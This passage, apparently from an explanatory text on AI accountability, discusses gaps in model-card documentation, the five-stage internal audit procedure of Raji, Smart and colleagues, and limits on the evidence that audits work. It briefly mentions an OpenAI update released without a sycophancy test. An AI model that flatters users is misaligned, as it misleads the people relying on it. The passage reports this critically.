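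Many developers now publish model cards, but they often leave out the sections on evaluation and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and found that these sections were among the least often completed, while the section on training was completed most consistently. Developers also cannot report results from tests they did not run. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for the April update, so a card could at best have disclosed that gap.

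### Internal audits

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a more demanding procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. A team inside the company, separate from the one building the product, audits it before release in five stages:

- Scoping: the auditors examine the product's purpose and the harm it might do.
- Mapping: they identify the people involved in building it and those it could affect.
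- Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including model cards.
- Testing: they check the system for the failures they consider most likely or most serious.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and recommend how to reduce the remaining risks, or whether to abandon the product.

Internal auditors can use confidential data and act before anyone gets hurt, which outsiders usually can't do. If Twitter's auditors had begun by asking who might be harmed by a badly cropped photo, they might well have tested photos of Black women separately. They might also have considered whether users should choose the crop themselves.

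The procedure is less likely to have changed OpenAI's decision. People inside the company had raised doubts before the release, but managers trusted the user trial more. Rakova and colleagues point out that internal audits work only if the company pays for them and lets the results affect its decisions. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* suggests that many ethics workers lack that support.

There is little evidence that internal audits prevent failures. Raji, Smart and colleagues demonstrated their procedure on imaginary products. A few of Rakova's interviewees said that their organisations had begun to review AI systems before release, but the study did not measure whether those systems did less harm. Companies seldom publish their internal audits, and when an audit stops the release of a faulty product, the public may never learn of it. Outsiders are therefore likely to hear more about the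 failures that audits missed than about those they prevented.
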